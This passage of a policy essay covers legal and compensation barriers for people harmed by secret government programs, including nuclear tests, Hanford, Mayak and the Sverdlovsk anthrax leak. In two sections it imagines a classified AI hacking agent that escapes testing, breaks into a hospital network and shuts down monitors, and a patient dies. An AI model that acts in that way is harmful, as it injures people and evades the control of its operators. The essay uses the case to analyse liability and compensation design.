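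Courts have also applied the exception to the government's failure to warn people in many other settings. In *Begay v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, used it to reject the uranium miners' claims that the government had failed to warn them of known dangers or to set safety standards. By 1987 courts had also used it to dismiss claims that officials had sold surplus jeeps without disclosing the vehicles' tendency to roll over, and that the Navy had not warned shipyard workers about asbestos.

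The strongest argument for the exception is that elected officials, not judges, should decide how much risk the public bears for national defense. Presidents approved each series of tests, and officials weighed public safety against the fear of falling behind the Soviet Union. If they chose badly, voters and Congress could respond. Without the exception, any decision to spend money on reducing one danger rather than another could lead to a lawsuit, because someone will always have been hurt by the danger given lower priority.

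This argument is much weaker for a secret program, because voters cannot punish a choice they do not know about. Voters in Nevada could see the explosions but did not know the radiation doses. The two-part test also creates a bad incentive, because an agency that writes a detailed safety rule and then breaks it may have to pay damages, while one that tells its staff to use their judgment probably will not.

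The law is not entirely settled. Cass (1987), in *The Discretionary Function Exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act*, a study for a federal advisory agency, called the exception a "continuing source of difficulty". In *Curtis Domme, Nora Bess Domme v. United States*, a Tenth Circuit judge later complained that two lines of cases reached basically opposite results. On one reading of the more lenient line, the exception covers almost any choice that involves limited resources. This conflict leaves plaintiffs some room to argue, though seldom over a failure to warn.

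### Soldiers who could not sue

Soldiers face another legal barrier. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable for injuries to service members that arise out of, or in the course of, military service. Courts have defended the rule mainly by arguing that soldiers already receive disability benefits without having to prove fault, and that lawsuits would set them against their commanders.

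Troops took part in many of the atomic tests. The military assembled 42,000 people for the first postwar series, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1946. Some later tests included troop maneuvers near the explosions because the services wanted to know how soldiers would react under battlefield conditions. In 1987, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of suits by military and civilian participants, relying on both *Feres* and the discretionary function exception (*In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation*). The test plans had set radiation limits but let commanders exceed them when a test required it, so the judges treated safety decisions as part of testing policy.

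A case decided the same year, *United States v. Stanley*, shows how harsh the bar can be when the program is secret. In 1958 James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered to test protective clothing and equipment. Army researchers secretly gave him LSD instead. He suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and he learned the cause only in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he could not seek damages from the officials responsible either, because his injury arose from his service.

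Benefits are a reasonable substitute for lawsuits when someone is hurt in a truck accident on a base, but they did much less for Stanley, who for 17 years could not have told a claims office what had happened to him.

### A law to protect the contractors

Because the government was hard to sue, test participants also sued the universities and companies that had helped run the tests, including the University of California and Sandia Corporation. In October 1984, five months after Jenkins's ruling, Congress passed a law that made the government the defendant in place of the contractor in any suit over radiation from the atomic weapons testing program. The government could then use all of its own defenses. The law also applied to pending suits.

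There was a reasonable case for the law. Government officials had decided when, where and how to test, and most of the contracts already required the government to cover the contractors' legal costs and any damages. Contractors told Congress that the suits took people and money away from their work and led the public to blame them for government policy. The Ninth Circuit observed that plaintiffs had enjoyed "the best of both possible worlds", since they could sue contractors without the Act's limits while the government guaranteed payment. It upheld the law against several constitutional challenges, including one over the loss of a jury trial.

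However, this reasoning supports making the government pay. When Congress moved the suits under the Tort Claims Act, it ensured that in most cases nobody would pay.

Outside the testing program, contractors were still partly protected from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine pilot who drowned when he could not escape from his helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not. The last condition gives a company a reason to disclose a hazard, but only to the government.

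### The Hanford suits

The 1984 law covered weapons testing but not plutonium production, so people downwind of Hanford could still sue DuPont and General Electric, which had run the plant. The litigation ran from 1990 to 2015.

The Hanford plaintiffs did not face the discretionary function exception, and they got further than the Utah families. In 2005 a jury awarded two people with thyroid cancer a total of more than $500,000, though most of the other test plaintiffs lost. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the companies were strictly liable and could not use the government contractor defense. Plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove negligence, but they still had to show that Hanford's iodine had probably caused each person's illness.

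In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's 2019 *Tom Foulds's Interview*, Foulds, a lawyer for several thousand of the plaintiffs, explained why the Hanford suits took so long. He said the companies were the defendants, but the Department of Energy controlled the defense and had to approve any settlement. The first judge dismissed the suits in 1998, and an appeals court later revived them. In 1999 the same judge bought land near Hanford and signed a statement for a lender that it was free of radioactive contamination, which was one of the questions in the case. He stepped down in 2003, after Foulds found the records. Foulds also said that the next judge refused to set a trial date for his thyroid cancer clients, which left the defendants little reason to settle on good terms.

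Foulds was on one side of a bitter dispute and was recalling events from many years earlier, but his most serious complaint is based on documents. The main scientific estimate of residents' doses came from a federally funded study that its sponsors presented as independent. Foulds quoted a letter proposing a meeting with the Justice Department so that "the litigation elements can be considered and worked into the study". He never accepted the study's figures, although the lead lawyers on his side agreed to use them at trial.

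He eventually recovered money for between two and three thousand people with underactive thyroids and about 300 with thyroid cancer, though he thought the amounts were inadequate. According to Karen Dorn Steele, the reporter who broke the Green Run story and one of his interviewers, the government reimbursed the companies' lawyers about $80 million. Private lawsuits backed by public money did get something to the injured, but very slowly and at great expense.

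### When the evidence itself is secret

In these cases, the government won mainly on the law or on the facts. It can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a case entirely if releasing it would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

In October 1948, an Air Force B-29 carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to give it even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows and awarded them $225,000. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three.

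Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no degree of need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that secrets are at stake. If the danger is clear from the circumstances, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private. The Court noted that the widows could have questioned the surviving crew instead. The widows settled for $170,000.

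About 47 years later, Judy Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found the declassified report through the internet. It showed that the Air Force had not installed heat shields required to prevent engine fires, and that the crew had not properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. It did not describe the secret equipment. The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the justices.

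In 2005 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected their claim. It held that the Air Force's sworn statements could reasonably be read as referring to details of the B-29 itself, then an important bomber, and not only to the equipment on board. That reading is possible, and a judge in 1950 could not easily have known which details of a bomber would interest the Soviet Union. Still, a judge who had read the report would have learned why the plane crashed, and no judge saw it in the case that set the rule later cases depend on.

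The privilege can also block a request for basic information about exposure. In 1994 former workers and workers' widows sued over Area 51, the secret Air Force base at Groom Lake in Nevada. They alleged that the base burned toxic waste in open pits and that the smoke made workers ill. They wanted the government to obey federal hazardous waste law, which would have required it to identify the waste, and to learn what the workers had breathed so that doctors could treat them. They did not ask for damages.

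The Air Force would not officially acknowledge even the base's name. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the site after the suits began, but in September 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from any requirement to disclose classified information about the inspection results. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the workers' main case. The court accepted that even harmless facts could reveal a secret when pieced together, and held that a court could not order the government to separate those facts from classified ones.

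This argument has some merit, because an analyst could infer from residues what coatings the Air Force was using on its stealth aircraft. But the workers needed medical information about their own bodies, and the courts could not give it to them without also making it public.

The Supreme Court has not cut the privilege back in recent years. In a 2011 dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, it held that when secrets prevent a court from deciding a valid defense in a contract case, the court should leave both sides where they were before the suit. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo Bay prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The prison's location was widely known, but the Court held that the government could refuse to confirm it because official confirmation might damage cooperation with foreign intelligence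 services. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

A day later, the Court unanimously decided *FBI v. Fazaga*, a suit by Muslim men in California who said the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. They relied on a law that lets judges review surveillance evidence in private. The Court held that this law does not displace the state secrets privilege. It did not decide whether the privilege should end the suit.

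### What a person injured by a secret AI system would face

No court seems to have ruled yet on an injury caused by a secret AI system, so this example is hypothetical. A government agency tests a classified AI agent that can break into computer networks. The agent gets into a hospital's systems and shuts down some of its monitors, and a patient dies.

Her family would know that the monitors had failed but would have no particular reason to suspect the government. A single computer failure looks like any other, while fallout left a pattern of illness across whole towns that people could notice. Jenkins's approach would help the family, since the two-year filing period would not start until they knew, or should have known, what had caused her death, but the agency might have deleted its logs by then.

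If the family did learn the cause, they would have to decide whom to sue. A claim against the agency would fall under the Tort Claims Act, which excludes injuries in foreign countries, so they would have no claim under it if the hospital were abroad. They could also bring a jury suit against the company that built the model, but the company could argue that the agency had approved the design. A claim that the agency supervised the company poorly would probably fail, since courts have treated supervision of a contractor as discretionary. The 1984 law covers only nuclear weapons tests, so it does not protect AI companies, but Congress could pass a similar law for them and apply it to a suit already under way.

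The exception would be the main obstacle to a suit against the agency itself. Officials would say they had weighed the risk of an escape against the need to understand a dangerous capability, and that telling hospitals would have alarmed the public and alerted adversaries. Under the reasoning in *Allen*, these are policy choices even if the officials made them badly. The family would have a better chance if a technician had carelessly departed from the approved test plan, because McKay noted that the exception does not necessarily protect such mistakes.

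To prove that, however, they would need the plan and the agent's logs, and the agency could claim the state secrets privilege over both. Suing the company would not avoid this problem. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit accusing Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of arranging CIA flights that carried prisoners to be tortured, after the government joined the case to claim the privilege. In the hospital case, the claim might be sincere, since the logs could show other attackers how to break into the same systems.

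The family would have the best chance if the agency had broken a specific rule, such as a ban on connecting the agent to the internet during tests. If the rule were public, they might be able to prove the breach without learning how the agent worked.

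## How can people be compensated when the cause cannot be proved?

A downwinder who had overcome the government's immunity and obtained every secret record would still have had to show that fallout caused her cancer, which in most cases nobody can do. Radiation can start a cancer, but so can many other things, and a doctor cannot tell from the tumor which was responsible. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* that occupational cancers look the same as cancers that arise spontaneously.

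Researchers can estimate the harm from fallout only by comparing groups. Suppose that 100 people in a region would normally develop leukemia over some period, and that 120 do after years of fallout from nuclear tests. Fallout probably caused about 20 of the cases, but nobody can tell which ones, and the chance that it caused any particular case is about one in six. A court that asks whether fallout was more likely than not the cause would reject the claims of all 120 patients, including those the tests had made ill.

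Congress has adopted two ways to compensate people when the cause cannot be proved, one for the public, test participants and uranium workers, and one for people who worked in nuclear weapons plants.

### Conditions of place, time and illness

One option is presumptive compensation, which pays anyone who meets set conditions of place, time and illness, without requiring proof of cause. Congress chose it in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of October 1990, after appeals courts had dismissed the suits over fallout and uranium mining. The Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014), the program's official page, calls the act a "non-adversarial alternative to litigation".

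A woman who lived in southern Utah from 1952 to 1954 and developed breast cancer in 1980 would qualify today. She would need to document her illness and her time in Utah, but not her radiation dose. Leukemia must have begun at least two years after the first exposure, and the other listed cancers at least five. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) gives the current conditions for each group. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* gives the original payment amounts.

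| Group | Main condition, besides a listed illness | Original payment | Payment now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | A year in a listed area during the testing period, or the whole of June 30 to July 31, 1962 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Test participants | Work at an atmospheric test, or on decontamination afterward | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | A year in mining, milling, ore transport or core drilling in one of 11 states, 1942–90 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
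| People near waste from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | Two years in a listed zip code after January 1, 1949 | None | At least $50,000, or $25,000 to survivors |

Most miners no longer need a radiation measurement to qualify, a change the Clinton administration proposed after ACHRE's inquiry. Miners who worked for less than a year can still qualify with one. If a claimant has died, the money goes to close relatives.

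The procedure is much easier for claimants than a lawsuit. Officials have 12 months to decide a completed claim, and if they miss the deadline, the claim succeeds automatically. A lawyer can charge no more than 2 percent of the award on a new claim. Between 1990 and August 24, 2026, the Justice Department approved 51,994 claims, worth about $3.4 billion. By comparison, the Hanford lawsuits took 25 years and led to payments for a few thousand people.

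The conditions still exclude many applicants. Over the life of the program, officials have denied about 15 percent of decided claims from downwinders, 34 percent from uranium workers and 41 percent from test participants. The payments are also modest. Congress did not tie them to the cost of living, and prices have more than doubled since 1990, so a downwinder's $100,000 buys less today than the original $50,000 did then.

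The design inevitably pays some of the wrong people. Many downwinders who received money would have had cancer without any fallout, and their neighbors with illnesses that are not on the list receive nothing even if fallout was the cause. Congress accepted these errors to avoid arguing over each tumor. That seems reasonable when the government caused the exposure and nobody can judge individual cases more accurately. But it makes the eligibility boundaries, which politicians draw, extremely important.

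### The people near the first bomb

On July 16, 1945, the Army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. The blast knocked people from their breakfast tables in the village of Tularosa, according to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later*. Residents learned what it had been only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. Afterward they often picnicked at the site and took home pieces of the green radioactive glass the explosion had made.

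The government disclosed the Trinity test within a few weeks, though people who picnicked on the site clearly did not understand the risk. Compensation took much longer. The 1990 compensation law covered people downwind of the Nevada tests but not the mostly Hispanic and Mescalero Apache communities near Trinity. Knowing about the harm was not enough for these communities to be paid, because Congress also had to make their area eligible, which it did not do until 2025.

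By then, many of the people who could have claimed in 1990 had presumably died, and some of the evidence had probably been lost. New Mexico's tumor registry can confirm a diagnosis for the Justice Department, so families don't have to search for medical records. But the registry only has records of cancers diagnosed after 1973 and partial records from 1966 to 1973, according to Los Alamos County's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Information* (2026). The family of someone who died of leukemia in 1955 would have to find proof of the diagnosis elsewhere.

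### Lapse, revival and a new deadline

The program closed to new claims on June 10, 2024. The Senate had passed a bill to extend and widen it, but House Republican leaders would not bring it to a vote, citing the cost. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that expansion would cost $147.1 billion over ten years.

Congress revived the program in the large tax and spending law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* (Kimball, 2025) attributes this partly to Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, whose vote the leadership needed. The Senate passed the law 51 to 50. The law covers Hawley's constituents near St. Louis, who lived with contamination from uranium processing. It also covers all of New Mexico, Utah and Idaho, more of Arizona, and areas near waste sites in Alaska, Kentucky and Tennessee.

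The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act does not cover people downwind of Hanford, or those in Las Vegas, Guam, Montana or Colorado. Kimball notes that recent modeling shows fallout from the tests spreading across much of North America, so any geographic boundary will exclude some exposed people. Still, it is hard to see a scientific reason for covering all of Idaho but none of neighboring Montana.

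Estimates of the narrower law's cost varied widely. Roll Call reported that it would add $49.5 billion in budget authority, or permission to spend, between 2025 and 2029, while Kimball put the total cost at $7.7 billion, though the two figures may measure different things. The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that it had awarded just over $1 billion under the revived law, with more than 67,000 claims filed and more than 14,000 approved since July 2025.

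More than 50,000 claims were still waiting or had failed, but the Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026) shows only two denials and 4,000 approvals under the new law by May 1. Officials may have decided the clearest cases first, so the approval rate could fall.

Claimants must file by December 31, 2027. Tina Cordova, a cancer survivor who co-founded a group for people downwind of Trinity, told reporters that two years would not be long enough to enroll everyone who should be. According to Cold War Patriots, a group that helps nuclear workers with claims, Congress accepted the short window to contain costs. A short deadline saves money by excluding people who hear about the program late or need time to find old records, even though their exposure was no smaller.

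A bill that Guam's delegate, James Moylan, introduced on August 17, 2026 would move the deadline to 2042 and raise payments to $150,000. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) lists the areas the bill would add, including Guam, Montana, Colorado, the rest of Nevada and Arizona, and the surroundings of Hanford. The bill would also accept affidavits as proof, which would help families whose records no longer exist, though at some risk of false claims. *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026*, from Rep. Moylan's office, describes a change that could matter more in the long run: groups the law does not cover could petition to be added. People near Trinity could have used such a process in 1991 instead of lobbying for decades. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

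### Reconstructing a worker's dose

The second answer is a program Congress created in 2000 for people who worked in the nuclear weapons complex. It pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers with cancer if officials find that radiation at work was at least as likely as not to have caused it. By the summer of 2026, people had filed 376,713 applications for this and a related benefit, and the government had paid compensation in 119,005 cases, according to the Department of Labor (2026).

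Officials first estimate how much radiation the worker received, a process called dose reconstruction. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) says the basic principle is to work out what radiation was present in a workplace and then place each worker "in time and space" within it. Scientists at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health give most weight to the worker's own measurements, such as badge readings or urine tests for radioactive material. If a badge reading is missing, they estimate it from the same worker's readings in nearby months or from co-workers' readings, according to CustomsMobile's *How will NIOSH add to monitoring data to remedy limitations*. They then convert the exposure into a yearly dose to the organ where the cancer began.

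Compensation depends heavily on what plant managers wrote down 50 or 70 years ago. The program's ombudsman reported in 2006 that in many cases exposure records had been lost or destroyed, or were "not maintained at the time of exposure" (Insurance Journal, 2006). He also warned that eligible workers might die while waiting for a result.

### From a dose to a probability

The Labor Department then uses software to turn the dose into a probability of causation. Suppose a person's ordinary risk of a cancer is *B* and radiation adds a further risk *E*. The probability that radiation caused the cancer is the added share of the total:

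PC = E / (B + E)

The excess relative risk, or ERR, is the added risk divided by the ordinary one, E / B. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *B* gives the usual form:

PC = ERR / (1 + ERR)

In the leukemia example, ERR is 20/100, or 0.2, and PC is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent. PC reaches 50 percent when ERR equals 1, meaning that radiation has doubled the person's risk.

The risk estimates come mostly from studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, adjusted for the worker's age, sex, type of cancer and, for lung cancer, smoking. Each step adds uncertainty. The dose may be wrong, slow exposure over 20 years may not have the same effect as a single flash, and Americans may respond differently from people in Hiroshima. Congress therefore told officials to apply the 50 percent test to the upper 99 percent limit of the estimate, which the true figure has only a 1 percent chance of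 exceeding, as eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* explains.

A hypothetical worker has a central ERR estimate of 0.25, so her PC is 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent, and she would lose in court. If the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a scale of multiples), with about a two-in-three chance that the true ERR lies between half and twice the central estimate, the 99 percent limit is 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. ERR at that limit is 0.25 × 2^2.33, or about 1.25, and PC is 1.25/2.25, or about 56 percent, so her claim would succeed. Under a 95 percent limit, PC would be about 44 percent and she would get nothing.

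The result also depends on how uncertain the estimate is, even when the central estimate stays the same:

| Likely error in ERR, up or down | Central PC | ERR at the 99% limit | PC at the 99% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | 20% | 0.64 | 39% | Denied |
| A factor of 2 | 20% | 1.25 | 56% | Paid |
| A factor of 3 | 20% | 3.2 | 76% | Paid |

So poor records can help a worker, if scientists can make some estimate. That is fair when the employer kept the records, because otherwise a plant could save the government money by measuring badly. The choice of limit can also decide real cases. Kim and colleagues describe a South Korean industrial inspector with leukemia whose probability of causation was 48 percent at the 95 percent limit and 53.8 percent at the 99 percent limit. The inspector received compensation.

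If 100 workers each had a true probability of causation of 20 percent, radiation would have caused about 20 of their cancers. A court would compensate none of them, while all 100 could qualify under the 99 percent rule. Paying each worker a fifth of the full award would match the total harm more closely, but the 20 or so workers whom the government had made ill would also receive only a fifth.

The rule is less generous in practice than it looks. By September 2015, 10,479 of the 37,155 claims that went through the calculation (28.2 percent) had reached the 50 percent threshold, according to Kim and colleagues. Many of the others probably involved low doses.

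### When the records are too poor even for an estimate

If scientists cannot estimate a worker's dose, the Labor Department has to deny the claim. The worker can then turn to the Special Exposure Cohort, which applies the presumptive approach within the workers' program. People from the same worksite can petition to join it. If the government agrees that it cannot reconstruct their doses and that the radiation may have endangered their health, it pays any of them who develops one of about 22 listed cancers, without requiring a dose estimate.

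The cohort exception has become the main route to compensation. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reported that about 70 percent of successful cancer claims came through it. Only a minority of successful claimants proved their case by individual dose, even though the industry issued radiation badges and employed health physicists, and the science of harm was unusually good.

Prostate cancer is not on the cohort's list, so a worker who has it must still rely on whatever dose scientists can estimate. The program covers only workers. A Hanford employee with thyroid cancer may receive $150,000, but a woman who grew up on a nearby farm, drank the milk and developed the same cancer cannot claim under either law.

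### Could either design work for AI harms?

In the earlier hypothetical, a family lost a relative after a classified AI agent shut down hospital monitors. They would face the same problem, because monitors fail for many reasons.

Presumptive compensation could handle this case fairly well. Instead of a list of counties, officials would need a list of the organizations whose systems the agent had entered. The covered dates would run from its first connection until technicians confirmed that it was gone. A short list of outcomes, such as a patient's death or injury during an equipment failure, would replace the illness requirement. A family that met all three conditions would be paid without learning how the agent broke in.

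The vaccine injury program presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed conditions if they appear within a set time. People with other conditions can still win compensation by proving the cause (Federal Register, 2026). A similar rule for AI would let people seek compensation for kinds of injury nobody had anticipated, which seem likely with a new technology.

The same approach could cover a secret model that helped officials make decisions about people. Instead of having been in a certain place at a certain time, claimants would need to have been in a file that the model processed during the weeks when a faulty version was running. The harm could be a refused visa or a wrongful detention, and a new decision made by a person might help these claimants more than money.

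Compensation based on lists of places and dates would work badly for harm that spreads without a boundary. If a government model produced propaganda that millions of people read, or if somebody used its leaked output to build a weapon, there would be no sensible way to choose which places or dates qualify. Congress faced a mild version of this problem with fallout and drew partly arbitrary lines.

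In principle, the probability formula also works for injuries from AI systems. If the affected hospitals normally had four serious monitor failures in a week and had ten in the week of the intrusion, ERR would be 6/4, or 1.5, and PC would be 60 percent. But the numbers would usually be tiny, and the 99 percent rule can then lead to payment even when there is no sign of excess failures. If the hospitals had only their usual four, the upper limit on the expected number would still be about 11.6. PC at that limit would be roughly two-thirds, so the government would pay everyone. Nuclear officials avoid this because they can draw on a study that followed many thousands of bomb survivors for decades. No comparable study exists for AI systems, so the presumptive design is the more practical of the two for now.

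Either design would need records kept from the start. The agency would need logs of every system the agent touched, with times and the version of the model that was running. The hospital would need its equipment logs, patient charts, and ordinary failure rate before the intrusion. Organizations often delete computer logs within months, whereas New Mexico families are filing claims over events in 1945. An AI law could copy the cohort rule and presume in favor of everyone on an affected network when the agency cannot produce its logs, so that deleting them would not save the government money.

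Congress could list the eligible counties in 1990 because the Nevada explosions had been visible and investigators had already published much about where the fallout went. For a secret AI program, the information needed for an equivalent list would exist only in classified logs. An official would have to compile the list and publish at least the names and dates before any family could apply.

Compensation under the 1990 act comes from general tax revenue, so the agencies that ran the tests lose nothing when a claim succeeds. Paying claims from an AI agency's own budget would give the agency a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to leave hospitals off the list.

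## How did other countries disclose harm from secret programs?

The people who uncovered the Green Run could request records, publish what they found and lobby Congress. Soviet citizens harmed by secret weapons programs had no such options, yet the main facts about the two worst known accidents came out after 32 and 13 years. Britain and France had courts and newspapers, but they tested their largest bombs far from home, and people near the test sites are still asking for records.

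### The explosion at Mayak

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the plant that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Its cooling system had failed, and the waste heated up unnoticed until it blew off a 160-ton concrete lid. People in the southern Urals saw bluish-violet colors in the sky, and the regional press suggested they were the northern lights. Thomas Rabl, a historian writing for the Environment & Society Portal, puts the release at 20 million curies. Most of it fell near the plant, but the wind carried about a tenth of it across a region where 270,000 people lived.

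Officials ordered farmers to slaughter their livestock and bury their crops, then emptied and demolished more than 20 villages without giving a reason. Rabl thinks everyone nearby could guess that something had gone badly wrong at Mayak, but not how much radiation they were receiving. Officials moved about 1,100 people out of the first four villages within 17 days, but left people in the other villages for between eight months and almost two years.

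The first account to attract wide attention abroad came 19 years later from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London. *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), his article for the British magazine *New Scientist*, is a history of how Soviet scientists came to oppose their government, and it covers the explosion in a few paragraphs. He got the year wrong and blamed nuclear reactions for what was a chemical explosion. But he was right that stored waste had overheated and exploded, and that the wind had carried the contamination a long way.

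Medvedev had once refused to do research in the contaminated area because the censorship rules would have barred him from publishing. He knew scientists who had accepted, and had noticed that their names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when censorship eased. After Western nuclear experts ridiculed his article, he went back to those journals for proof. Soviet ecologists had published studies of radioactive lakes, plants and fish without explaining how the radioactivity got there, and the areas were much too large for an experiment to explain the contamination. In 1980 John Trabalka and two colleagues at Oak Ridge, the American nuclear laboratory, confirmed that the contaminated zone existed, mainly from the same papers.

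The Soviet government admitted the 1957 explosion in June 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster and during Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, officials said they had evacuated more than 10,000 people, that nobody had been hurt, and that they had kept the accident secret because it happened at a military plant. Medvedev had written of hundreds of deaths. Neither account of the toll is reliable, since doctors could not tell which later cancers the accident had caused.

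### What the CIA knew and did not say

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) heard about the accident long before Medvedev wrote about it. In May 1958, Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair independently told its sources that there had been an accidental atomic explosion, usually saying that scores of people had died. This became public in November 1977, when an American citizens' group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, obtained 14 CIA documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency withheld 15 others, mainly on national security grounds, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

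Rabl argues that the CIA had a clear picture of the Kyshtym accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the image of the new nuclear industry and avoid questions about safety at Hanford. An internal CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), supports part of this. A panel advising the agency's director had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. Staff recommended against it because Americans were arguing intensely about nuclear power and radioactive waste storage, and the CIA might "get caught in the middle of this one".

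The same memo casts doubt on how well the accident was understood. It dismissed a massive explosion in a nuclear waste store as "a scientifically incredible event", although that is what had happened. If the memo had been published in 1978, it might have misled people as much as the silence did.

The silence about Mayak could have done harm in the United States too. Like Mayak, Hanford kept radioactive liquid waste in underground tanks, and around 1990 American officials were still trying to find out whether chemicals in some of them could explode. A public warning about Mayak in 1960 would have given Hanford's neighbors, and perhaps its engineers, a reason to ask about the danger 30 years earlier.

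### Anthrax on the wind

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed Soviet city of 1.2 million. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés printed a brief report of a germ accident, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

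This time the US government spoke out. A leak from a weapons laboratory would suggest that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and the Reagan administration repeated the charge for years. US intelligence agencies had said nothing about Mayak, where disclosure would have embarrassed the American nuclear industry. These two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that a rival government will expose a harm when doing so suits it.

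A rival's accusation is also easy to disbelieve. The US government had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators could not substantiate the claim. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence on Sverdlovsk, told a US Senate hearing in 1989 that it supported the Soviet explanation.

In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he replied that "nobody asked me about it". The next month, Meselson arrived in the city with a team of American and Russian researchers.

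The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so researchers had to reconstruct the outbreak from what was left. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they used grave markers, lists that hospitals had kept, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Their most useful source was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The researchers interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list to find out where each victim had been in the first days of April.

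Investigators could determine where 66 patients had been, including some who had survived. Of these, 57 had spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south from a military microbiology facility to the edge of the city, and three others lived in it. Five men who normally lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip. One family still had a diary showing that the classes began on Monday, April 2.

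This made it possible to date the leak. Records from the city's airport showed that on April 2 the wind blew along the line of the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening, which it rarely did during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away. Tainted meat could not plausibly explain why the deaths followed that line.

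The map showed where the spores came from, but not what the facility had been making. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, so the facility could have been doing defensive research. American weapons experts thought pounds must have escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons organization who had defected, said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People who had worked in the program later said the leak happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

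The cover story probably increased the number of deaths. Officials warned people about uninspected meat, burned meat at checkpoints and gave antibiotics to patients' households. They also offered vaccination in the district where most patients lived. Anthrax spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness. By my count from the team's case table, at least 23 of the 66 people who died fell ill on or after April 13, 11 or more days after the leak. If the military had admitted the leak at once, doctors could have given antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind, and some of those 23 might have lived.

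Both Soviet admissions came about twelve and a half years after the first émigré report that attracted attention abroad. In each case, outsiders had made the official story hard to believe, but the government abandoned it only under new political leadership, and even then not completely. Yeltsin promised pensions to the families in April 1992, but nearly ten years later the survivors had apparently never received the increases. In 1998 a Russian general responsible for biological defense still denied that the facility had caused the outbreak.

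### Australia investigates British bombs

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off Western Australia in October 1952 and tested others on the mainland until 1957. The Australian government had agreed to the tests and at first had little interest in investigating them. By the early 1980s, veterans of the tests and Aboriginal people were telling reporters about illnesses, and some Aboriginal people described a black mist that rolled over their camp after a test in 1953. In 1984, Australian scientists found much more plutonium on the surface of the Maralinga test site than British reports had led them to expect.

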